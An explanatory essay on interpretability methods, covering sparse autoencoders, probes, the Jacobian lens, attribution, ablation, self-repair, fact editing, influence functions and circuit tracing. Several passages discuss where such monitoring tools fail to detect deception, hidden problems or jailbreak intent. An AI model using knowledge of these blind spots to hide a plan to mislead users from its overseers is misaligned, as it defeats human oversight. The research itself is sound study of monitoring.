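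The dictionary's entries come without labels. To label one, researchers look for what the passages that activate it have in common, then check which next words it makes more likely. Reading only the passages with the strongest activity is misleading, because many polysemantic units appear to have one meaning there. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from eleven levels of activity. One co-author scored dictionary entries and units without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for dictionary entries and 0 for units, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the unit represented. The team also had a language model write labels and then use them to distinguish the words that an entry or unit promotes from random words. It was right 74% of the time for dictionary entries and 58% for units, compared with 50% for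 guessing.

### What the early dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 units in its multilayer perceptron. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries, and examined one with 4,096 most closely. One of its entries responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single unit matched this entry, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the entry at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

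It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using activations from halfway through the network. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Holding this entry at ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

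Another entry was active on mistakes in computer code, including a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased its activity, the model produced an error message for code that was correct. When they set its activity far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

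This kind of intervention, known as steering, is better evidence than a readable label. The autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on how the rest of the network uses them, so an entry may not have the effect its label suggests. However, a value ten times the maximum puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own, so steering shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour, not that it normally does.

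### What a good reconstruction can hide

A dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly. To measure how much the errors matter, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. This did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as deleting the layer when the dictionary had 4,096 entries, and 5.5% as much when it had 131,072. Making the dictionary 32 times as large removed about three quarters of the damage, which fits their expectation of a long tail of features that each matter a little.

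The reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Making the dictionary larger brought diminishing returns, because about 65% of the entries in the largest one were dead (not active on any of 10 million tokens), which left around 12 million in use.

Even a good reconstruction would not show that the dictionary contains the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. This could happen if a few strong, common features account for most of the variance, or if many of the learned directions are mixtures. These percentages may not carry over to language models, whose features may be easier or harder to find, but the gap shows that a figure like 65% is weak evidence of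 how many features a dictionary has found.

Better training objectives may not close the gap. Newer designs rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active entries. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who tested the method on practical tasks, warns that lower reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to whether a dictionary is useful.

### Features that split and features that go missing

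A dictionary's features tend to split as the dictionary gets larger. If they were the network's true features, they should eventually stop changing. With 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, they found three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded the passages and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. With 16,384 entries, they found many more base64 features.

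They suggest that the network has many similar features packed closely together, and that a small dictionary summarises them. On this view, the coarse dictionary and the fine one can both be useful, and there is no need to settle on a correct size. This is a reasonable defence of splitting, and the third base64 entry is a good example of a dictionary revealing something no one had thought to look for. The defence is weaker when entries leave out cases that their labels plainly cover.

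The sparsity penalty can directly cause such omissions. Suppose a network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and t for whatever else is distinctive about the word "short". One dictionary lists s and t separately. Another lists s and a merged entry that points halfway between s and t.

| Word | Activations | Separate entries | Penalty | With a merged entry | Penalty |
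|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | s | s at 1 | λ | s at 1 | λ |
| "short" | s + t | s at 1, t at 1 | 2λ | merged entry at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, but the one with the merged entry has the lower penalty. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the entry for "starts with S" is active on "sun" but not on "short". Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed the general one. Something similar may have happened in the one-layer model. The main Arabic entry was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", and another entry specific to Arabic was active on exactly those examples.

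Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an entry as an alarm. If an entry labelled "deception" is inactive, the text might contain no deception, or it might contain a kind that has its own entry. Reading more examples on which the entry is active won't reveal the gap, because the missed cases aren't among them.

### New starting weights and scrambled networks

A dictionary should also not depend much on chance. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, gave it its own dictionary, and looked there for counterparts to four entries from the first. The activity of the best matches correlated with that of the original entries at 0.92 for DNA sequences and for Hebrew, 0.91 for Arabic script and 0.85 for base64. The agreement is strong, but the team had picked these four entries because they were easy to analyse, so they may not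 be typical.

We can expect less agreement elsewhere because different dictionaries can have the same loss. If a network spread the times of day evenly around a circle, a dictionary might cover them with eight entries, one for every three hours. Rotating all eight by an hour would leave the loss unchanged, so the autoencoder's random starting weights would determine whether a researcher got an entry for mid-afternoon or late afternoon. Real activations are less symmetrical, but two dictionaries can still differ wherever several solutions have nearly the same loss.

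Bricken and colleagues also tested whether readable entries require a trained network. They shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices, then trained a dictionary on the scrambled model's activations. Many of the entries were easy to label, such as ones for the tokens "span" and "file". This is unsurprising, because even a scrambled network receives a different input for each token, and some of that difference survives in its activations. The researchers could not make much sense of the other entries, and concluded that training creates structure beyond what is in the data. Still, a readable label is weak evidence that a network learned a feature, especially if the label names a single word. It is more informative to change the entry and see what happens to the output, because an entry that merely reflects patterns in the data would not be expected to push the output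 in the direction of its label.

### The contest with simple probes

The most damaging results come from tests of whether dictionaries help with a practical task. These tests usually compare them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations that a researcher fits to labelled examples of one concept. A probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it might fit accidental patterns in its examples. A detector that uses only a few readable dictionary entries seemed less likely to do this.

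In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of this idea. They built detectors for harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. The detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and performed very well. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

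In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detectors under a broader range of conditions: few labelled examples, one answer much more common than the other, some wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Dictionaries sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers had hoped for a different result, and they write in their post that promising gains kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative to compare against.

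These tests are limited because a probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. A dictionary needs no labels, so its natural use is discovery, as with the base64 entry. But claims that dictionaries are useful for discovery also need a comparison with other methods. Marks and colleagues (2024) used dictionary entries to identify and remove bias from classifiers, but deleting gendered words also does well on their task. Dictionaries also helped researchers in an auditing game, where they looked for a hidden problem in a model, but searching text by meaning was a good alternative.

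A decomposition can be useful without being unique or complete. If an entry leads a researcher to an unexpected behaviour that further tests confirm, it doesn't matter that another dictionary would have different entries. But searching a dictionary cannot establish that a model has no representation of something, such as a plan to mislead its users, because the dictionary may lack most of the network's features and its entries may miss cases they seem to cover.

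### Directions for words a model could say

A sparse autoencoder learns directions first, and they are labeled later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead started with the tokens in a model's vocabulary and found, for each token, the direction in a layer that makes the model more disposed to output it. They call such representations "verbalizable".

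Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from what happens when one nudges the activations h of a layer very slightly. The nudge changes the final layer at the same position in the text and at later ones, and the Jacobian is the table of these changes. On a single prompt, it would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the word happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

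J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in h)

Multiplying h by J estimates h's typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output weights then convert that estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are used to interpret h, so the method doesn't require training a dictionary.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the reading in the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, random swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model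 worked out the animal first, rather than that the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8".

About 25 of these token directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. They affected the model's answers more than that small share would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the unspoken middle steps without the lens and split each into a part made of token directions and a remainder. The token part held roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the token directions, swapping it changed the answer on only 6% of trials.

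This also matters for sparse autoencoders, because one trained on squared error gains little from capturing a component with a small share of the variance, even if that component determines the answer. The missing 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore matter much more than its size suggests, or much less. The two methods may complement each other, since in some layers the dictionary entries best aligned with token directions affected the next layer more strongly than the token directions themselves. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the underlying structure.

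Much of what a model does either does not appear in the lens or does not depend on what appears there. When asked to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. The information was available both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to state it or reason with it. A well-practised harmful behaviour could also fail to appear in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these directions would be enough to catch one.

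It is also hard to predict which tasks depend on token directions. In the experiments, removing the most active ones barely affected multiple-choice questions, but it lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, to well below Haiku 4.5's. Yet according to Anthropic's plain-language summary, token directions are not involved in recalling simple facts.

The lens has other limitations. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up clearly. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The readings are also unordered lists. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, just as the list of active features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" does not show who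 loves or hates whom.

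## Why behaviour is hard to credit to parts of a network

Even a complete list of the features active on an input would not show which of them were responsible for the output, partly because "responsible" can mean several things. A part is necessary if the output changes without it, and sufficient if it produces the output whatever the other parts do. It might also contribute on average, across many combinations of the other parts, or be a good place to intervene to change the output. A part of a neural network often meets some of these criteria but not others, and most attribution methods measure only one of them.

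### Two parts and one output

If parts A and B of a network are both active and the output is 1, the network could be computing A OR B, where either part is enough, or A AND B, where both are required.

The simplest test is ablation, which here means setting a part's activation to 0. In the OR network, removing A or B alone changes nothing, so someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the AND network, removing either part destroys the output, so each seems fully responsible for it.

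Activation patching runs a network on two inputs, a clean one that produces the output of interest and a corrupted one that does not, and copies an activation from one run into the other. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one, called noising, tests whether a part is necessary for the output. Copying the other way, called denoising, tests whether the part is enough to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that noising finds both A and B in the AND network but neither in the OR network, while denoising does the reverse.

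Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit instead. Imagine switching on the parts one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, S is any set of parts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are active. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S join before i. In the OR network, the first part to join gets all the credit, and in the AND network, the second to join does. Each part joins first in half of the orders, so each gets ½ in both networks.

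| Test | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Output after removing A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output after removing A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Output after restoring A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley division is fair, but it doesn't show the difference between the two mechanisms. It can also assign 0 to a part that affects the output. In the exclusive-or network with both inputs on, each input has a Shapley value of 0 because it raises the output by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins second.

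One can tell whether two parts combine as OR or AND by taking the output with both parts active, subtracting the output with each part alone, and adding the output with neither. The result is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) develops a more general version of this idea. When the inputs to an OR gate are usually off, it classifies most of their causal power as redundant, because turning on either input is enough to turn on the output. Most of the causal power is synergistic for an AND gate whose inputs are usually off.

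A language model with 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets. That is too many to test, so researchers can only estimate Shapley values from a sample. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks and that tests of single components will therefore miss real causes. Some backups act only when the main cause is absent, and a researcher can find them by ablating the main cause and looking for components that start to matter. If two causes are active at the same time, as in the OR network, the researcher has no clear place to look and may have to search over sets of components.

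### Heat maps over the input

Most people first see attribution as a heat map over a picture. Gradient saliency, the basic method, calculates ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how sensitive a label's score S is to a very small change in each pixel xᵢ. This can miss causes in the same way as ablation. For example, a network might compute OR as the smaller of A + B and 1. When both parts are at 1, their sum is 2, so a small change to either part doesn't affect the output and both gradients are 0.

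Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between x̄ and x

For the OR network, with a baseline of 0 for both parts, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each part gets ½. If the AND network computes the larger of A + B − 1 and 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, and each part again gets ½. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients therefore doesn't distinguish the two networks here.

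A more basic worry is that a heat map may have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of its training examples right, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on new images, so a map that reflects what a network has learned about the labels should differ between the two networks.

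Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gave almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the weights. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of an image classifier were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0, so the shape of a white digit is visible regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network at all, produces images that closely resemble some saliency maps.

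*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation may therefore be informative on some tasks, but the original result still means that highlighting a plausible part of the picture is not enough reason to trust a map.

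*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem is more fundamental for methods with two properties that seem desirable, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

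An input feature can receive the same attribution in two models even when increasing it would have opposite effects on their outputs. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone. In one version, the score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline income to 1 at the applicant's income and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 halfway between those incomes, falls back to 1 at the applicant's income and keeps falling. The score differs by 1 between the baseline and the applicant in both versions, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. But a higher income would help the applicant in the first version and hurt in the second.

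The theorem extends this to models with many features. If the class of models is flexible enough, no rule that uses a feature's attribution to tell which of two behaviours the model has near the input can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce models on which such rules fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which way a feature moved the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is limited evidence against heat maps, because each test concerned a single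 pixel and people usually look at whole regions.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablating an internal component measures an actual change in the output, so it seems safer than reading a heat map, but it can also change what the rest of the network computes.

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can estimate its direct effect, which is how much that output raises the score of the predicted token with everything else held fixed. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the effects of any resulting changes in later components. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt later components that rely on the missing one.

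In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most prompts and layers, later layers partly compensated when an attention layer was ablated. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. After the ablation, a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer. Some later multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. These changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where the reaction was strongest. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and that researchers had suspected of causing such self-repair.

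Self-repair makes credit ambiguous, as in the OR network. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate when it is removed. The first answer seems better for a researcher who wants to know how the network normally works, but the backups matter just as much if the aim is to stop the behaviour.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes running on ordinary text. They found self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for the missing head, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the network might make up for most of the loss on one token, hardly any on another, and more than all of it on a third.

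Some self-repair involves no backup component. Before a language model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which a head directly contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the removal also shrinks the stream, so that the remaining contributions are 2% larger after the division, the final score is 14.79. The score then drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

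An ablation score also depends on what replaces the head's output. A researcher can replace it with zeros, with the head's average output, or with its output on an unrelated text. For one head in a small model, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even where the head had been helping. Two researchers who ablate the same head can therefore reach different conclusions about it if they use different replacements.

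More recent work has found that layers counteract each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open-weight models, each layer's contribution tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on, so it comes from training rather than from the models' design. It was also absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

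Direct effects have this problem too. If a layer adds a feature and the next layer removes part of it, the first layer's direct effect overstates how much of the feature reaches the output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove those that do not fit the context. That would make many of a layer's contributions provisional, but the cosines alone cannot confirm it because they measure only how much the layers oppose each other, not what they add or remove.

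### Finding a fact and changing it

The place where a model stores a fact seems to be the place to change it. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find such places. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few layers, which makes causal tracing a form of denoising, and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

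Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, which edits the weights of one layer to change the model's answer. They chose the layer partly from average tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicted the success of individual edits, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

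Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. These tests matter because ROME alone may leave little to predict, since it achieved an average of more than 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer tested except the last.

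Their explanation is that tracing finds activations that carry information about the fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing requires weights whose alteration can override that information. Those weights may be in an earlier or later layer. The result therefore does not show that tracing is wrong about where the information is, but it does undermine a common argument in interpretability research, that changing a behaviour by intervening where it was located proves the location was right.

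Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument more directly. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by shifting activations at 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch found that the same kind of shift worked much worse at 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads, both sets did about as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five were as effective, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false. The chosen heads' original advantage came from the way the researchers had calculated the shift, so it was not strong evidence that those heads are special.

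Other studies suggest that the connection between location and editing depends on the method and the model:

- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one fact, and the results did tend to fall in a similar region of the model.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one, called LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing worked well across a much wider range of layers.
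- *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that location does help if researchers target the components that look up a fact, rather than the ones that turn it into an answer. Edits there held up better when the prompt had a different format and when someone tried to retrain the model to recover the fact.

The high correlation for LLaDA is consistent with the finding of Hase and colleagues, because they compared different facts at the same layer. Tracing could find the best layers on average and still fail to show which layer is best for a given fact. The unlearning result challenges their finding more, because it uses a stricter measure of success. Edits at many locations may change the answer to one prompt, but far fewer may remove the fact however someone asks for it.

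### Credit to training examples

Researchers can also attribute a network's behaviour to its training data. The direct way to find out how much an example mattered is to remove it, retrain the network and see what changes. Repeating this for every example takes too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result without retraining.

Let n be the number of training examples, and let ∇L(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the weights. Let H, the Hessian, be the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If training has reached a minimum, removing z changes the weights by approximately

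(1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z)

and changes the loss on a test input t by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training example z changes with the weights. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ converts it into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying that change by ∇L(t) gives its effect on the loss for the test input t.

A model with one weight that always predicts the same number is trained on the answers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as its loss. Its best prediction is their average, 4. The gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so removing that example should change the prediction by about −6/4, to 2.5. The actual new prediction would be 2, the average of the other three. The estimated change is 25% too small because removing one of four examples is a big change to the training data. With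 a thousand examples, it would be 0.1% too small.

Deep networks violate the formula's assumptions. Doubling the bias and all the weights that feed into a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so at a minimum the loss is completely flat in some directions and H has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, a constant of 0.01 multiplies the pull by 91, while a constant of 0.001 multiplies it by 500. Training also often stops before it reaches a minimum, and retraining from different random weights can change an output more than removing one example does.

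Influence functions are also harder to apply to large language models. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, for instance by ignoring interactions between layers. They can use the resulting scores to look for training passages that push a model towards a particular answer. But retraining a large model to check the scores usually takes too much compute, so a high score suggests that a passage had this effect without confirming it.

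Redundancy is also a problem. If two passages in the training data state the same fact, removing either one may change very little, while removing both could keep the model from learning it. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example, so both passages could get low scores even though the model learned the fact from them.

### Asking a narrower question

Attribution can still be useful despite the failures above, many of which arise when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients, which are linear but not complete, reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change in the feature is small enough. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at that task because they also depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far from the input.

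Researchers can often test the effect of a larger change by making it and running the model again. To find out whether CLIP would have recognised the apple without the paper label, a researcher can remove the label. The same approach works inside a network if the researcher specifies which parts to change and what to replace them with. In the OR network, testing whether the output survives without A, and then without both A and B, gives clear results that together reveal more about the mechanism than a credit of ½ for each part.

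Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs such a test might need. They consider ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, and a model whose output can't change too steeply. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, detecting a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. This is practical for a small model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. To test a thousand pixels this way, a researcher would first have to group them into a few regions.

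## Why the computation between input and output is hard to follow

Tests can show which parts of a network matter for an output, but not how those parts produce it together. To learn this, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features or components and the connections between them that carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Even a complete list of features would not be enough to find a circuit, because a feature's effect depends on which other features are present and on the routes its information takes.

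### What a list of features leaves out

The effect of a fixed weight depends on the input. In the AND network, which computes ReLU(A + B − 1), the weight on A is always 1, but A affects the output only if B is present. If someone knew which ReLU units were on, a stack of ordinary layers would reduce to one weighted sum, which is easy to analyse. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, and each pattern can give a different sum.

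In a transformer, attention adds another complication. To decide what to bring to position i in the text, an attention head computes a query qᵢ there, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ at each position j up to i. Its output is

output at i = sum over j of aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

An attention head computes the numbers aᵢⱼ, called the attention pattern, from the text, so the connections between positions change with every input. A full explanation has to cover both what information the head moved and why it moved information from those positions.

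Because the residual stream connects the layers, information can pass through or skip any attention or perceptron block. An 18-layer model with one block of each kind per layer has 2³⁶ routes from input to output, or about 69 billion. Most of these routes probably carry very little information, but usually more than one matters.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". On one route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, so there is no simple yes or no answer to whether the model worked out the state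 first. The researchers found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt.

### Drawing a graph of one calculation

The method behind these findings comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It relies on a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a multilayer perceptron's output from its input, so it can stand in for the perceptron in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs at that layer and all later ones:

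a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) lists the strength of each feature there, and ŷ(l) is the estimate of the perceptron's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts E and D to make the estimates accurate while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

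Substituting these estimates for all the perceptrons gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the test excluded the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

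To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, then add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. The local model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

If attention and normalisation are held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is the strength of s multiplied by the weight from s to t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes stand for features, input tokens, possible outputs and the corrections, and those that stand for corrections are called error nodes.

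Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups, so the simple diagrams they publish depend partly on their judgement.

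### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can run every problem with two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activate each feature. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed several parallel routes. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature for adding two numbers with those endings, which activated features for "the sum ends in 5". On others, features for the rough size of the two numbers activated features for "the sum is near 92". Together, the routes favoured 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

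The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table. An intermediate step like this is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers:

input(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c

Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5. It would have to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But the formula gives

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

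because both sides contain the same terms. If both inputs on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model, setting each group to the negative of its usual value. When they did this to the "ends in 6" features, the whole final-digit route weakened, the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. This is the expected answer if the model kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the final digit. However, doing the same to the "ends in 9" features gave 91, when by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. The experiments are good evidence that the routes are separate, but they do not show exactly how the routes combine.

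The table feature also works outside arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The model predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the table feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that the circuit is general, since the text contains no explicit addition problem.

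Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled features when they relied on examples of text. They thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the examples. They saw the error in the full table of additions, but no such table exists for a concept like "harmful request".

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in those cases the account captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

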